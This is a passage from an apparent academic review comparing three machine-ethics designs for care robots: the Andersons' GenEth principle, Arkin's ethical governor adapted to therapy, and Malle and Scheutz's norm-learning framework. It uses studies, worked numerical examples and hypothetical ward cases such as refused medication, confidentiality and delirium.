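The adaptor was also moved to healthcare. Pettinati and Arkin estimate the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy with a formula like the one for the robot's guilt, using thresholds set for each person.

They divide shame into five components. The patient may feel out of place, feel abandoned, be ridiculed by the caregiver, see himself as flawed, or have the flaw confirmed by failing at an ordinary task. The robot estimates these components mainly from the patient's words. They cite a study in which Parkinson's patients used more negative language when talking about frustrating activities, but their nonverbal behaviour hardly changed. The robot also uses heart rate, gaze and a worsening tremor as evidence. The caregiver scores for empathy by letting the patient tell his story, naming what he feels, sharing a similar experience, or praising him as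 a person apart from his disease.

The robot calculates both scores only in exchanges where the patient shows shame and the caregiver has a chance to respond, or where the caregiver stigmatises him directly. If the gap between shame and empathy goes outside set bounds, the robot alerts the caregiver with a subtle gesture. With invented numbers, the robot acts if shame is 12, empathy is 5 and the largest acceptable gap is 4. Because the scores accumulate over the conversation, kindness at the start could make up for an insult later.

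Even so, this design fits the clinical problem better than the six rules do. It relies on what the patient says instead of his facial expression, and it checks how the caregiver treats him. Its weakness is that turning heart-rate readings into a number for shame involves a lot of guesswork.

The group later tested parts of this idea. Pettinati, Arkin and Shim (2016) studied whether people would open up less with a robot in the room. An interviewer asked 44 people twelve personal questions, such as whether they had ever been pressured into something that made them ashamed. None of the participants were recruited as patients. For one group, a remote-controlled robot turned its head towards whoever was speaking. For another, the robot sat still, and for the third, a stuffed toy replaced it. The depth of people's answers did not differ between the groups. With 13 to 16 people in each group, the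 study could easily have missed a small effect.

*A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) then replaced the shame score with six problem states taken from a school of conflict mediation. In one, the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive. In another, the patient withdraws or pushes the caregiver away.

Their 2019 study tested software for recognising these two states. Each of 28 students had to agree with an actor on an argument about a campus gun law, while the actor deliberately provoked conflict. Half the students had the more powerful role, like a caregiver's, and the rest had the less powerful one, like a patient's. The software used a microphone and a webcam, and the researchers compared its results with the judgements of two people who watched the recordings.

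| State | Share of the software's detections that the raters confirmed | Share of the raters' cases that the software found |
|---|---|---|
| Less powerful person withdraws or is hostile | 42% | 38.5% |
| More powerful person is inattentive or aggressive | 51.6% | 21.1% |

The software missed almost four out of five cases of the behaviour that a patient most needs protection from. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests that the states are hard even for people to recognise. Some errors arose because students spoke loudly when they were excited, a problem that applies directly to the yelling rule. Pettinati and Arkin concluded that early interventions should be positive and assume nothing about how people feel, but the governor's question about whether the patient is upset does make such an assumption.

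### Whom the rules watch

In 2017 Arkin told Weng that occupational therapy guides now set the acceptable bounds, in place of the laws of war. He gave the example of a patient and a caregiver who start yelling at each other. But the yelling rule that Shim and Arkin published measures only the patient's voice. Of the six rules, only the one on safety mentions anything happening to the caregiver, and none detects a caregiver who insults, ignores or talks down to the patient.

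The sources of the rules probably explain this. The laws of war protect the weaker party by restraining whoever holds the weapon. When Arkin's group moved the architecture to healthcare, they replaced those laws with a manual written for therapists, who are the stronger party. The manual advises them on difficult patients, so rules drawn from it will test for difficult patients.

None of the rules would respond to the caregiver's mistaken belief that the quiet patient is depressed. If she stayed silent long enough, the withdrawal rule would fire, and the robot might remark that she wasn't speaking much and ask whether she felt bad. It would then be repeating the misreading it was supposed to correct. Since masking also affects the voice, a symptom of her disease may even trigger the rule.

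Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz suggest a different list of situations for a mediator to watch for, in which others misunderstand, rush or blame the patient, or deprive her of agency. They also describe an experiment in which a robot summarised a patient's progress for a healthcare provider. When the robot talked about the patient's choices and difficulties instead of her compliance, participants thought the patient was more competent, honest and self-disciplined. Describing a patient this way addresses the misjudgement itself, and the robot can do it before anyone misbehaves.

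Some caregivers want the opposite kind of help. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz cite interviews in which people caring for relatives with dementia wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and get the relative to take medication or exercise against the relative's wishes. Such a robot may be useful, but it would be siding with the caregiver.

The rule on staying seated raises the same issue. Its description says the patient has an obligation to remain until the session ends, and Shim and Arkin treat leaving as an attempt to avoid a difficult situation. But a competent adult may end a therapy session for a good reason, a bad one or none, and respect for autonomy means accepting that. The rule treats a patient who has decided to stop the same as one who has wandered off in confusion or gone to the toilet, because the seat sensor detects only that the chair is empty. The robot can only ask the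 patient to come back, so the interference is mild, though a public request can still embarrass them.

Other researchers link dignity to independence. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) includes an early model in which a robot protects a person's dignity by giving only as much help as she needs, to preserve as much of her autonomy as possible. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers were generally more positive about robots that supported patients' autonomy or reduced their physical vulnerability, and more sceptical of robots that seemed to replace human contact.

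### When doing nothing is not safe

In the military design, a broken sensor usually leaves the weapon unused. This default doesn't offer the same protection in a therapy session, where holding back means staying silent. If the adviser hands the patient a drug that once made him ill, but the reaction is missing from his file, the robot says nothing because the safety rule's condition stays false.

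The harm caused by a robot's inaction depends on who else is monitoring the patient. In the home simulated in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, a remote care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week. If that robot did nothing about a missed dose of heart medication, a day or more could pass before anyone noticed.

Speaking isn't a safe default either. With a dead microphone, the governor would classify a talkative patient as withdrawn, and with a faulty seat sensor it would call back someone who had never left. These mistakes embarrass the patient, which is the harm the project set out to prevent.

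So the designers have to decide, for each rule, which mistake is worse. The safety rule should probably fire on weak evidence and the yelling rule only on strong evidence. Shim and Arkin's format allows this, since each rule has its own conditions. Experiments can show how often a given threshold leads to a mistake, but someone still has to decide how many needless interruptions are worth one prevented drug reaction.

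The safety rule still resembles the weapon's default, because its only response is to ask everyone to stop. Stopping is right when a drug is dangerous, but if a patient has refused her heart medicine, stopping the session leaves her without it when she needs the robot to fetch a nurse. Pettinati and Arkin's 2018 design handles inaction better in one respect, because doing nothing is one of the interventions the robot can select.

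Arkin's group later turned from clinical manuals to surveys. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked ordinary adults what a robot should do when it sorts pills with an older person or plays a game with a child. They also asked ethics experts to apply formal theories, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care, to the same scenes. In the pill-sorting task, where mistakes are dangerous, the ordinary adults and the experts applying most of the theories were cautious about letting the robot deceive a person who was doing badly.

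## How does a robot in Malle and Scheutz's framework learn norms from people?

Chen and colleagues surveyed the public's views once. Malle and Scheutz want a robot to keep learning from the people it works among, starting before it enters the building and for as long as it stays.

Malle and Scheutz call the wider ability moral competence and divide it into five elements. The robot needs norms, a moral vocabulary (words for norms, violations and responses to them), and the ability to judge what others do, act within the norms itself, and communicate about both. Suppose a care robot mistook a patient's silence for sleep and failed to report that she had missed her heart medication. Under its norms, it should have reported the missed dose, and acting on them now means finding the nurse. Vocabulary and communication let it tell the nurse, "I should have told you at eight. I thought she was asleep,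 and I'm sorry." It would use moral judgement to evaluate an aide who saw the untouched tablet and walked past.

Judging, acting and communicating all depend on norms, but Malle and Scheutz think nobody could program them all in advance, because there are too many, they vary with the context, they come in degrees, and people change them. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, add that people seldom state norms aloud or put them on signs, so a designer can't just look them up. A robot that works in a dozen kinds of place, with three variants of each (patient alone, doctor present, visitor present) and fifty possible actions, already has 1,800 combinations to consider.

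### What a norm consists of

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm by five parts. ElliQ's reticence about medication in front of guests would look like this on a ward, with invented numbers:

- Community: the staff and patients of one ward.
- Context: a patient's room while a visitor is there.
- Action: talking about her medication.
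- Deontic force: -0.8, where -1 is the strongest prohibition, 0 means the action is merely permitted, and +1 is the strongest prescription.
- Prevalence: 0.9, because nine in ten staff members comply.

Deontic force separates norms from shared preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee but don't demand that others do, whereas they do demand that everyone queue for coffee. Force and prevalence usually rise together, but not always. If everybody on a ward insists on hand-washing but half the staff skip it, a robot that only counted behaviour would conclude that washing is optional.

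People seem able to use ordinary words to express how strong a norm is. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people agreed on the order of terms such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden", or "called for", "expected" and "required". Malle could distinguish five levels of prohibition and five of prescription. A nurse could therefore teach the robot without giving it numbers. But the studies measured how strong the words sound, so they don't settle how much a "required" action should count against two "expected" ones.

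When the robot plans, prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals it already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing them. A prescription to notify the nurse about a refused heart drug would therefore make the robot go and find her, whereas the original ethical governor could only approve or block actions that other software proposed.

Malle and colleagues treat the robot's interest in saving time or energy as another norm, "be efficient", and give it a force of 0.3 as an example. The robot is penalized for breaking a norm but not rewarded for keeping one, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for every object it avoids hitting. Scheutz had objected to weighing energy against moral considerations at a fixed rate. This proposal still has a rate, but the community sets it and can vary it by context.

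### Which norms come to mind

To find out how people organise norms, Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of eight everyday scenes: a library, a boardroom, a beach, a cave, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom and a vegetable harvest. Each person saw four of them and had a minute per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". The researchers merged answers with the same meaning and kept the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene, 80 of each in total.

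Seventy of the 80 prescriptions (87.5 per cent) made the list for only one scene. The 2020 paper gives 37 of 80 (46 per cent) for prohibitions, but its breakdown counts 41 repeated prohibitions, which leaves 39. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives 48.8 per cent, or 39 of 80, so the later figure is probably correct.

The 2021 paper adds a recognition study with 322 usable participants. They saw the same scenes and answered yes or no to 14 actions for each, seven from that scene's list and seven from the lists for other scenes.

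| Question about the action | Yes, for actions from this scene's list | Yes, for actions from other scenes' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Is it prescribed here? | 95% | 51% |
| Is it permitted here? | 98% | 65% |
| Is it prohibited here? | 83% | 68% |

People said yes to about half of the prescriptions that the researchers had borrowed from other scenes. So the 87.5 per cent figure reflects which norms come to mind in a place and overstates how far norms are confined to it, as Malle and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for the robot because the 2020 design treats any action outside a context's norm set as irrelevant there. If nurses asked about the corridor never mention washing their hands, the robot will treat hand-washing as irrelevant there, even though all of them might have said yes if asked about it directly. Designers could reduce this risk by asking staff to name actions and also to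 judge a list of candidates.

People also named fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. They confirmed a scene's own prescriptions in about 1.1 seconds and its prohibitions in about 1.5 seconds. The researchers' explanation is that a scene brings to mind what to do, while a prohibition comes to mind only when somebody considers the forbidden act. If that is right, nurses asked to list a ward's norms will leave out many prohibitions, and the robot will learn of one of these only when it proposes to break it.

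The participants were online workers, mostly white, and none of the scenes was set in a hospital. Malle and colleagues intend the method to produce a "starting norm base" rather than a complete catalogue. For a nurse-assistant robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved.

### Combining reports that disagree

Members of a community will not all give a robot the same answer about a norm, so *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle) attaches an interval [α, β] to each norm. The lower number, α, is how much the evidence supports the norm, and the upper number, β, is 1 minus how much the evidence counts against it. The gap between them represents what the robot doesn't know.

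The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical way of combining uncertain evidence. An interval can distinguish ignorance from disagreement, which a single probability of 0.5 can't. A robot with no evidence has [0, 1], while one that has heard from hundreds of people who split evenly has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5].

Each new report moves both ends of the interval:

- new α = p1 × old α + p2 × the report's α
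- new β = p1 × old β + p2 × the report's β

The weights p1 and p2 add up to 1 and determine how much the robot relies on what it has already learned and on the new report. In a simplified version, a clear "yes" counts as [1, 1] and a clear "no" as [0, 0]. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the robot is learning whether visitors may stay during the medication round.

| Report | α | β |
|---|---|---|
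| None yet | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 |
| Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.271 | 1 |
| No | 0.9 × 0.271 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.244 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

Three unanimous reports leave the robot well short of certainty, and one dissenter lowers both ends without undoing what it has learned.

With these weights, each report shrinks the gap to nine tenths of its previous size, whatever the answer is. After four reports the gap is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 0.656, just as it would be if all four people had said yes. The width therefore depends only on the number of reports. Disagreement affects the interval's position, so a robot that acted whenever the interval was narrow would act confidently on norms on which the ward is evenly divided.

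Fixed weights also favour recent reports. If a hundred people say yes and the next seven say no, the interval drops to about [0.48, 0.48]. This is useful when a norm has really changed, as when people suddenly stopped shaking hands during the COVID-19 pandemic, but less so when one family has complained repeatedly in an afternoon. The published algorithm sets the weights afresh at each step, so designers could count every report equally by shrinking the weight on new reports as evidence builds up.

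### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated agents that walk from a library into a boardroom, learning as they go which actions people permit in each place. They used answers from the recognition experiment as the agents' observations. One agent always knows which room it is in, while the other is unsure near the doorway, so it counts what it learns there towards both rooms, to different degrees.

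| Permitted action | Share of people who said yes | Agent sure of its location | Agent unsure at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

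The agent that was sure of its location learned that the same action can be acceptable in one room and not in the other. Where it had no evidence, its interval stayed at [0, 1]. For all ten norms with survey data, its interval included the share of people who said yes.

The unsure agent's interval missed that share for six of the ten, though two of the misses were by only a hundredth. It concluded that talking in the library is mostly acceptable because it counted boardroom answers as library answers. It was also more confident despite being less accurate. For the four actions with data from both rooms, its intervals were about 0.22 wide against 0.37, because it used the doorway reports twice. A care robot with the same fault might hear staff chatting in the corridor, attribute the chat to the patient's room, and become surer with every conversation that talking there is fine.

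The researchers point out that an agent could compare its intervals with survey figures to discover that it is misreading its location. However, the two simulated walks are more a demonstration than a test, and the agents received plain yes-or-no answers. A robot on a ward that saw two aides whispering would have to work out whether that shows approval of whispering. The agents also learned only whether people permit an action, not how strongly they demand or forbid it.

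### Teaching by correction

Deontic force comes from the second part of the programme, which Malle and colleagues call the norm-learning game. The robot begins with the starting norm base and plays with people from the community it will join:

1. A teacher puts the robot in an imagined situation. For example, it is at the front desk, and the supervising nurse asks it to take Ms Jones's medication to her room.
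2. The robot proposes a sequence of actions, such as collecting the drug, going down the corridor, entering through the open door and handing it over.
3. The teacher corrects the plan.
4. The robot changes its norm base and tries again with this or another task.

The teacher can correct three kinds of mistake. If the robot has the wrong context, she says that they aren't in the patient's room yet. If a norm is missing, she adds it, such as the need for the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication. If a norm has the wrong force, she tells the robot that announcing itself matters more than going straight in, even when the door is open. The robot keeps both actions in its norm set and adjusts their strengths.

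Because the game takes place in text, and later in virtual reality, nobody gets hurt when the robot proposes a harmful action. That makes it a good way to teach prohibitions, which a robot would rarely see anyone break in a well-behaved community and which nurses might not think to mention. The robot can also analyse the feedback from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask about them.

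The planned first version is much more limited. The teacher names the context, so the robot doesn't have to recognise it. She can add only actions the robot can already perform, and she gives feedback in a few fixed forms.

### Quiet, or announce yourself?

A nurse-assistant robot might start with the norm "when in a patient's room, be quiet" and later learn "when in a patient's room and delivering medication, announce yourself". Malle and colleagues say these norms contradict each other only superficially. In their view, all the formal ways of integrating them amount to identifying variants of the context. "Delivering medication" is a variant of "in a patient's room", and the robot activates an extra norm in that variant.

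In the new variant, the teachers can cancel "be quiet", in which case the robot speaks. If they leave it in place, the robot has to compare the forces of "be quiet" and "announce yourself". Suppose being quiet has a force of 0.6 and announcing yourself 0.8. Entering silently would violate the stronger norm, so the robot speaks.

This comparison becomes less reliable when more norms apply. Malle and colleagues described a method in 2019 that adds up the forces of all the norms an action would violate and picks the action with the lowest total. Announcing its entry takes the robot time, so it also breaks "be efficient", which has a force of 0.3 in the example. The total for speaking is now 0.9, higher than the total for staying silent, so the robot enters silently. A teacher can't fix this by telling the robot that announcing matters more than being quiet, because it already ranks those two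 correctly. She would have to notice that the quiet and efficiency norms together had outweighed the stronger norm to announce.

The 2020 paper also suggests requiring the robot to ask a supervisor before trading off norms whose force is below a threshold, such as 0.5. Taken literally, this rule would have the robot ask about weak norms and settle conflicts between strong ones by itself, which seems the wrong way round.

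A good aide would solve the problem by announcing herself softly, because she knows that the quiet lets patients rest and the announcement keeps people from being startled. The five parts of a norm include neither purpose. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz regard this as a general challenge for machines that learn norms, because rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. They doubt that learning from data alone can capture it.

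With the refused tablet, a robot might learn "when a patient refuses her medication, notify the nurse" with a force of 0.7. It would then report a refused vitamin as readily as a refused heart drug until a teacher separated the two contexts. In this framework any nurse can teach such a distinction, whereas GenEth relied on an ethicist.

### Built and measured since 2020

Malle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a full test of their model was "yet to come". The group has since built and studied parts of it.

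*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes the main piece of working software. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 50 coloured squares and has to learn which colour is the goal and which colours are prohibited, like rooms it must not enter. A teacher can respond to a move by naming the correct action, which makes the robot more likely to choose it in that place, or by scoring the action the robot took, which makes that action more or less likely in proportion to the score.

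The teachers were also programs. More instruction tended to reduce norm violations, and more scoring tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent scoring was the best compromise. The teachers' scoring method also affected the results. When they scored the robot by the long-term consequences of its current behaviour, a far-sighted robot reached the goal but broke many norms, while a short-sighted one followed the norms but rarely reached the goal.

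This shows that one algorithm can learn from both kinds of teaching, but it leaves out most of what makes the framework distinctive. A prohibited colour is prohibited everywhere on the grid, so the norms don't depend on context. The robot also stores each norm as a reward or penalty for entering a square, and *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* likewise treats a set of context-specific norms as a reward function. In 2020 the group had argued against measuring norms in units of reward, because the value of complying is often symbolic and can change, and had proposed deontic force as the common unit instead. Reward functions are easier to build, but a robot that uses them can't tell a community's demand from any other source of reward.

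In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, and 89.5 per cent of them both instructed it and evaluated its proposals. They changed their method as the robot improved or failed. This supports the decision to build software that accepts both instruction and evaluation.

Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, measured people's trust in a virtual healthcare robot over 15 training trials. Some participants taught the robot and others only supervised it. The experimenters scripted the robot's progress from frequent mistakes to near-perfect performance. The teachers lost less trust at the start than the supervisors, trusted the robot more on additional tasks, and gave themselves more of the credit for its improvement. Because the improvement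 was scripted, the teachers' trust and their sense of having taught the robot are not evidence that a robot has learned anything. A hospital that let its own staff train a robot would need to check separately what the robot does.

*What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), from the same group, argues for another way to store norms: behaviour trees, which are branching sequences of checks and actions that a robot runs through repeatedly. They suit norms that depend on context, because a check such as "is a visitor present?" can be placed directly above the action it governs.

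By late 2026, other researchers had begun to test norm learning in groups of software agents. In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer joins a community with a hidden norm and has 200 steps to infer it while doing its own task. Breaking the norm brings a public sanction. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that an agent can't succeed by recalling familiar customs. *Reading the Room* (2026) runs a similar test on language models with 48 "silly" norms, such as replacing "because" with an invented word.

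These tests isolate learning much better than the earlier studies did. But arbitrary norms have no moral reasons behind them, so learning all fifty shows that an agent can pick up local customs, not that it understands why a ward is quiet at night.

### When the community is wrong

The definition of a norm doesn't require it to be good, so a cruel custom can be a norm. If the aides in a care home talk over confused residents and criticise colleagues for slowing the round by stopping to listen, a robot that learned this norm perfectly would talk over residents too.

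The bias may also be less obvious when the people who teach the robot share one background and don't realise that others live differently. A receptionist robot that learned from mostly secular Europeans might ask every visitor to uncover her face, and some Muslim women would have good reason to object. A vote among users doesn't solve this, because it could still leave 49 per cent of them with a robot that behaves badly by their standards. On a ward, it also matters who counts as the community. If only staff play the norm-learning game, the robot learns what staff demand of patients. The rules in Arkin's patient-care governor were one-sided in the same way.

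People may teach norms they privately dislike. Psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students were uncomfortable with heavy drinking but went along with it because they thought their peers approved. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. A robot that watched those students would learn that drinking is expected, and its own behaviour would add to the false evidence that everybody approves.

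Malle and colleagues' partial answer is that the norm-learning game might lead teachers to notice limits, biases and contradictions in their own norms. That could work where the teachers disagree, because the robot can point out the inconsistency. It wouldn't help in the care home where every aide talks over the residents, because their feedback would be consistent. Hsiung and colleagues also propose that a robot ask people to resolve their disagreements, but leave this for future work.

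Another reply is that a robot that can learn norms can also unlearn them. *A willingness to be vulnerable* (2021) argues that social robots should enter personal relationships only if they can respond to open-ended social correction, such as praise and blame, which fixed rules don't allow. A robot that can be corrected has an advantage over one with a fixed list, provided that the people with reason to complain can correct it, including the residents whom nobody listens to.

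*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) simulates agents that learn existing norms and then comply with them, but it notes that people also ask what a norm is for and whether following it makes sense. It recommends a more ambitious approach, in which machines follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and form new norms by agreement when that is worth the effort. Building such a machine would answer much of the objection. But a robot that judges when a norm makes sense needs some standard besides the norms, and Malle and Scheutz's framework doesn't supply one.

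The Andersons take their verdicts from ethicists who agree, which excludes some bad customs but also the people who live on the ward. A more practical compromise is to let the community teach most norms but prevent it from changing a few. For instance, designers could fix the prohibition on deceiving a clear-headed patient at -1 and have the robot ignore any feedback that would weaken it. Someone would still have to choose the fixed norms, but a short list is much easier to defend in public than a whole norm base.

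### Would people demand the same of a robot?

In the norm studies, participants imagined themselves in a human role, such as a farm worker. A robot that follows the resulting norms will disappoint people who expect something different from machines.

In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues published two online experiments with 316 participants. Participants read about a repairman or a repair robot who could divert a runaway train, saving four miners but killing one. They expected the robot, more strongly than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed it more if it didn't. The results suggested that people apply different norms to robots than to humans.

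Later work supports only part of this. In 2025, Malle, Scheutz and several co-authors reported 13 studies using variants of the same dilemma, with more than 7,000 participants in the United States and Japan. People had broadly similar views on what a human and a robot should do. The difference in blame held up, with people blaming a human less than a robot for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. One possible explanation is that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a machine, though the evidence for this was mixed.

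The result is reassuring for the norm studies because it suggests that designers can start from what people demand of each other. Blame is more of a problem because it is one of the signals a robot is supposed to learn from. These experiments didn't test whether the pattern carries over from runaway trains to wards. If it does, a robot that stands by while a patient refuses her heart drug will get harsher feedback than an aide who does the same. A robot that learned from that feedback would become quicker than the staff to call the nurse and to override a patient who wanted to be left alone.

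## Which of the three can apply a moral reason to an unforeseen case?

A robot that has learned to call the nurse quickly will often be right to call her, whatever is wrong with the patient. Whether it has generalised depends on whether we mean that the same software runs in a new job, that the robot does the right thing there, or that it does so because of the fact that makes it right.

The software in all three designs can be reused in new settings. The Andersons used GenEth for driving as well as medication, Arkin's group adapted the governor from weapons to therapy, and the norm-learning game could run in any community with people willing to play it. But people have to supply new duties, rules or norms for each setting.

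One can check whether a system responds to a moral reason by changing the relevant fact and seeing whether its verdict changes, as with the robot that only counted refusals.

None of the three groups tried the four cases below. The Andersons' published medication principle determines what their system would do, and readers can check this by hand. The other two designs need some invented content. Suppose the hospital has given the patient-care governor one medication rule, which is to notify the overseer if a patient refuses a critical-list drug that is due. Suppose also that the norm-learning robot has learned three norms, "notify the overseer when a patient refuses medication" (force 0.7), "leave a patient alone when she asks" (0.3) and "be efficient" (0.3). Notifying breaks the last two norms (total force 0.6) and staying silent breaks the first (0.7), so the robot notifies.

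### An untried mix of harm and benefit

Anderson and Anderson never scored harm and benefit together in a training case. Suppose a patient refuses a drug that would both prevent harm and clear up debilitating symptoms. Compared with leaving her alone, notifying scores 2 better on harm, 4 better on benefit and 2 worse on autonomy, so the principle favours notifying. This verdict on a new combination is right, and it depends on the right facts, because without the harm and the benefit the principle would favour leaving her alone.

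Now suppose the two differ, as when a patient refuses a strong painkiller because it would make her sleep through her daughter's only visit this month. If the robot notifies the nurse, the nurse will probably persuade her to take it. Notifying therefore scores 2 better than not notifying on harm, but 4 worse on benefit and 2 worse on autonomy.

- Notifying compared with leaving her alone: Δharm = 2, so the harm clause holds.
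- Leaving her alone compared with notifying: Δbenefit = 4, so the benefit clause holds.

Each action is preferable to the other, so the robot reaches no verdict. If the ethicist had graded the daughter's visit as a small benefit, the second comparison would fail and the robot would notify.

The governor notifies if the painkiller is on the list and does nothing otherwise. The visit makes no difference because it isn't part of the rule. The norm-learning robot notifies because its norms don't distinguish between drugs. Both systems reach a decision more readily than the Andersons' in this case only because they leave out the considerations that make it hard.

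### A patient who doesn't want her family told

The second patient refuses her heart tablets and says that her son, the overseer on file, must not find out that she is ill. The Andersons' principle includes no duty of confidentiality. Because harm is at stake, it favours notifying the overseer, so the robot tells her son. It would do so even if the disclosure were scored as a more serious violation of autonomy, because the harm clause applies however serious that violation is. If the tablets had offered only a small benefit, the robot would have accepted her refusal and told no one, but not because she had asked for secrecy.

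An ethicist could enter this case with the verdict "do not notify". Because this verdict would contradict an earlier one, GenEth would prompt the ethicist to add a new feature, such as keeping a confidence. But the best action is probably to call the nurse instead of the son, which is not one of the dilemma's two actions.

If the drug is on the list, the governor also tells the son. A rule's verdict depends only on its predicates, the conditions that the software can assert as true or false, so two situations that agree on every predicate must get the same verdict. The rule that protected the simulated funeral had a predicate for a cultural landmark but none for mourners, so it would not have protected the same funeral in an open field. The separate estimate of harm to bystanders also has no term for what is wrong with bombing a funeral.

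Adding predicates would shrink this gap, but someone has to think of each one. A prohibition on disclosure would protect the secret, but in Arkin's original ordering it would also override the duty to report a missed dose.

The norm-learning robot has the best chance here, because a real ward probably has a strong norm against discussing patients with their relatives. If a nurse has taught the robot this norm, and the robot recognises that notifying this overseer means talking to a relative, it won't tell the son. If the nurses never mentioned the norm, the robot treats disclosure as irrelevant and tells him. A nurse could teach it the norm in one sentence, but by then it may already have told the son.

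### A refusal made in delirium

A patient with delirium, a sudden confusion often caused by an infection or a drug, refuses a tablet that would make her slightly more comfortable. Her refusal would normally be a reason to leave her alone, but here it is part of the evidence that something is wrong, and a nurse should know about it.

The Andersons' principle favours leaving her alone. Notifying scores 2 points higher on benefit, but the benefit clause requires a difference of 3, and it scores 2 points lower on autonomy. The differences were the same for the clear-headed patient who declined a little comfort.

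The form of the principle rules out any other result while the scores stay the same. Each clause contains only lower bounds on the duty differentials. Take two actions and improve the first one's score on a single duty:

1. The differential on that duty rises, and the others don't change.
2. A clause holds when every differential is at or above its bound, so every clause that held for the first action still holds.
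3. In the reverse comparison the differential falls, so no clause that failed for the second action can start to hold.

GenEth never produces a clause with an upper bound, so a better score on a duty can never count against an action. A refusal could count in favour of notifying only if some clause had such a bound, for example Δautonomy ≤ -1. GenEth also fixes the direction of each duty once, when the user confirms whether to maximise or minimise the feature.

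Adding training cases can't remove this limitation. If an ethicist enters the delirious patient's case with the verdict "notify", GenEth reports a contradiction with the comfort case. The ethicist can add a feature, such as sudden confusion, or change the scores on the grounds that leaving a delirious patient alone doesn't respect her autonomy. Either way, a person changes what the numbers represent. MedEthEx already scored a doubtful refusal lower than a fully autonomous one, so it could give the refusal less weight but could not make it count the other way.

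Rules and norms have no such restriction. A programmer can write one rule for "refused and delirious" and the opposite rule for "refused and not delirious". A community can give "leave a patient alone when she asks" a force of 0.3 in ordinary rooms and -0.6 with delirious patients. But someone has to write the rule or teach the context, and the robot has to recognise delirium.

As currently designed, the governor does nothing, because a comfort drug isn't on the critical list, and the norm-learning robot sends a notification. Notifying is right, but the robot would do the same if she were clear-headed, so its response doesn't depend on her delirium.

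### From the ward to physiotherapy

The robot now helps in a physiotherapy gym, where a man refuses to bend his new knee joint any further because it hurts. In this setting, "notify" means telling the physiotherapist.

Anderson and Anderson would not carry the medication principle over to physiotherapy, because they count it as an advantage of GenEth that ethicists can find different features and duties for each domain. If a hospital did, the knee case would produce the same deadlock as the painkiller case. Persuading the patient to continue hurts him, which is a harm, but lets him walk again, which is a large benefit, so the principle makes each action preferable to the other. That conflict might come up now and then on the ward, but most physiotherapy involves it.

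The governor's medication rule never fires, because no drug is due. The therapy rules that Shim and Arkin wrote would fire too often. A man who shouts with effort would hear "Let's calm down now", and if he stood up to exercise, the seat rule would make the robot call him back to his chair. The software would be working correctly, but its rules use sitting still and speaking quietly as signs that a session is going well.

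Norms carry over only as far as the robot recognises the new place as a familiar one. If it classes the gym as another patient's room, it applies "be quiet" there and fails to encourage anyone. If it classes the gym as new, it has no norms for it, even though Malle and colleagues' recognition study suggests that many of the ward's norms would probably still apply. But it would start with an interval of [0, 1] for every norm in the gym, which the designers could use as a signal to ask. This interval represents complete uncertainty, which neither the Andersons' principle nor the governor can represent.

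| New case | Andersons' principle | Governor | Norm-learning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller refused because of a visit | No verdict: each action beats the other | Notifies if the drug is on the list | Notifies |
| Heart tablets refused; son must not know | Tells the son | Tells the son if the drug is on the list | Tells the son, unless it has learned the ward's norm on privacy |
| Comfort drug refused in delirium | Leaves her alone | Does nothing | Notifies, as for any refusal |
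| Knee exercise refused | No verdict if carried over | Ignores the refusal; may tell him to sit down | Applies the ward's norms or none |

Only the Andersons' principle applies known moral reasons when they occur in a new combination, as it did with the drug that both prevents harm and brings a large benefit. It is also the only one whose form prevents a reason from counting for an action in one case and against it in another. How much that matters depends on whether moral reasons do change in this way.

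### Can one fact count both ways?

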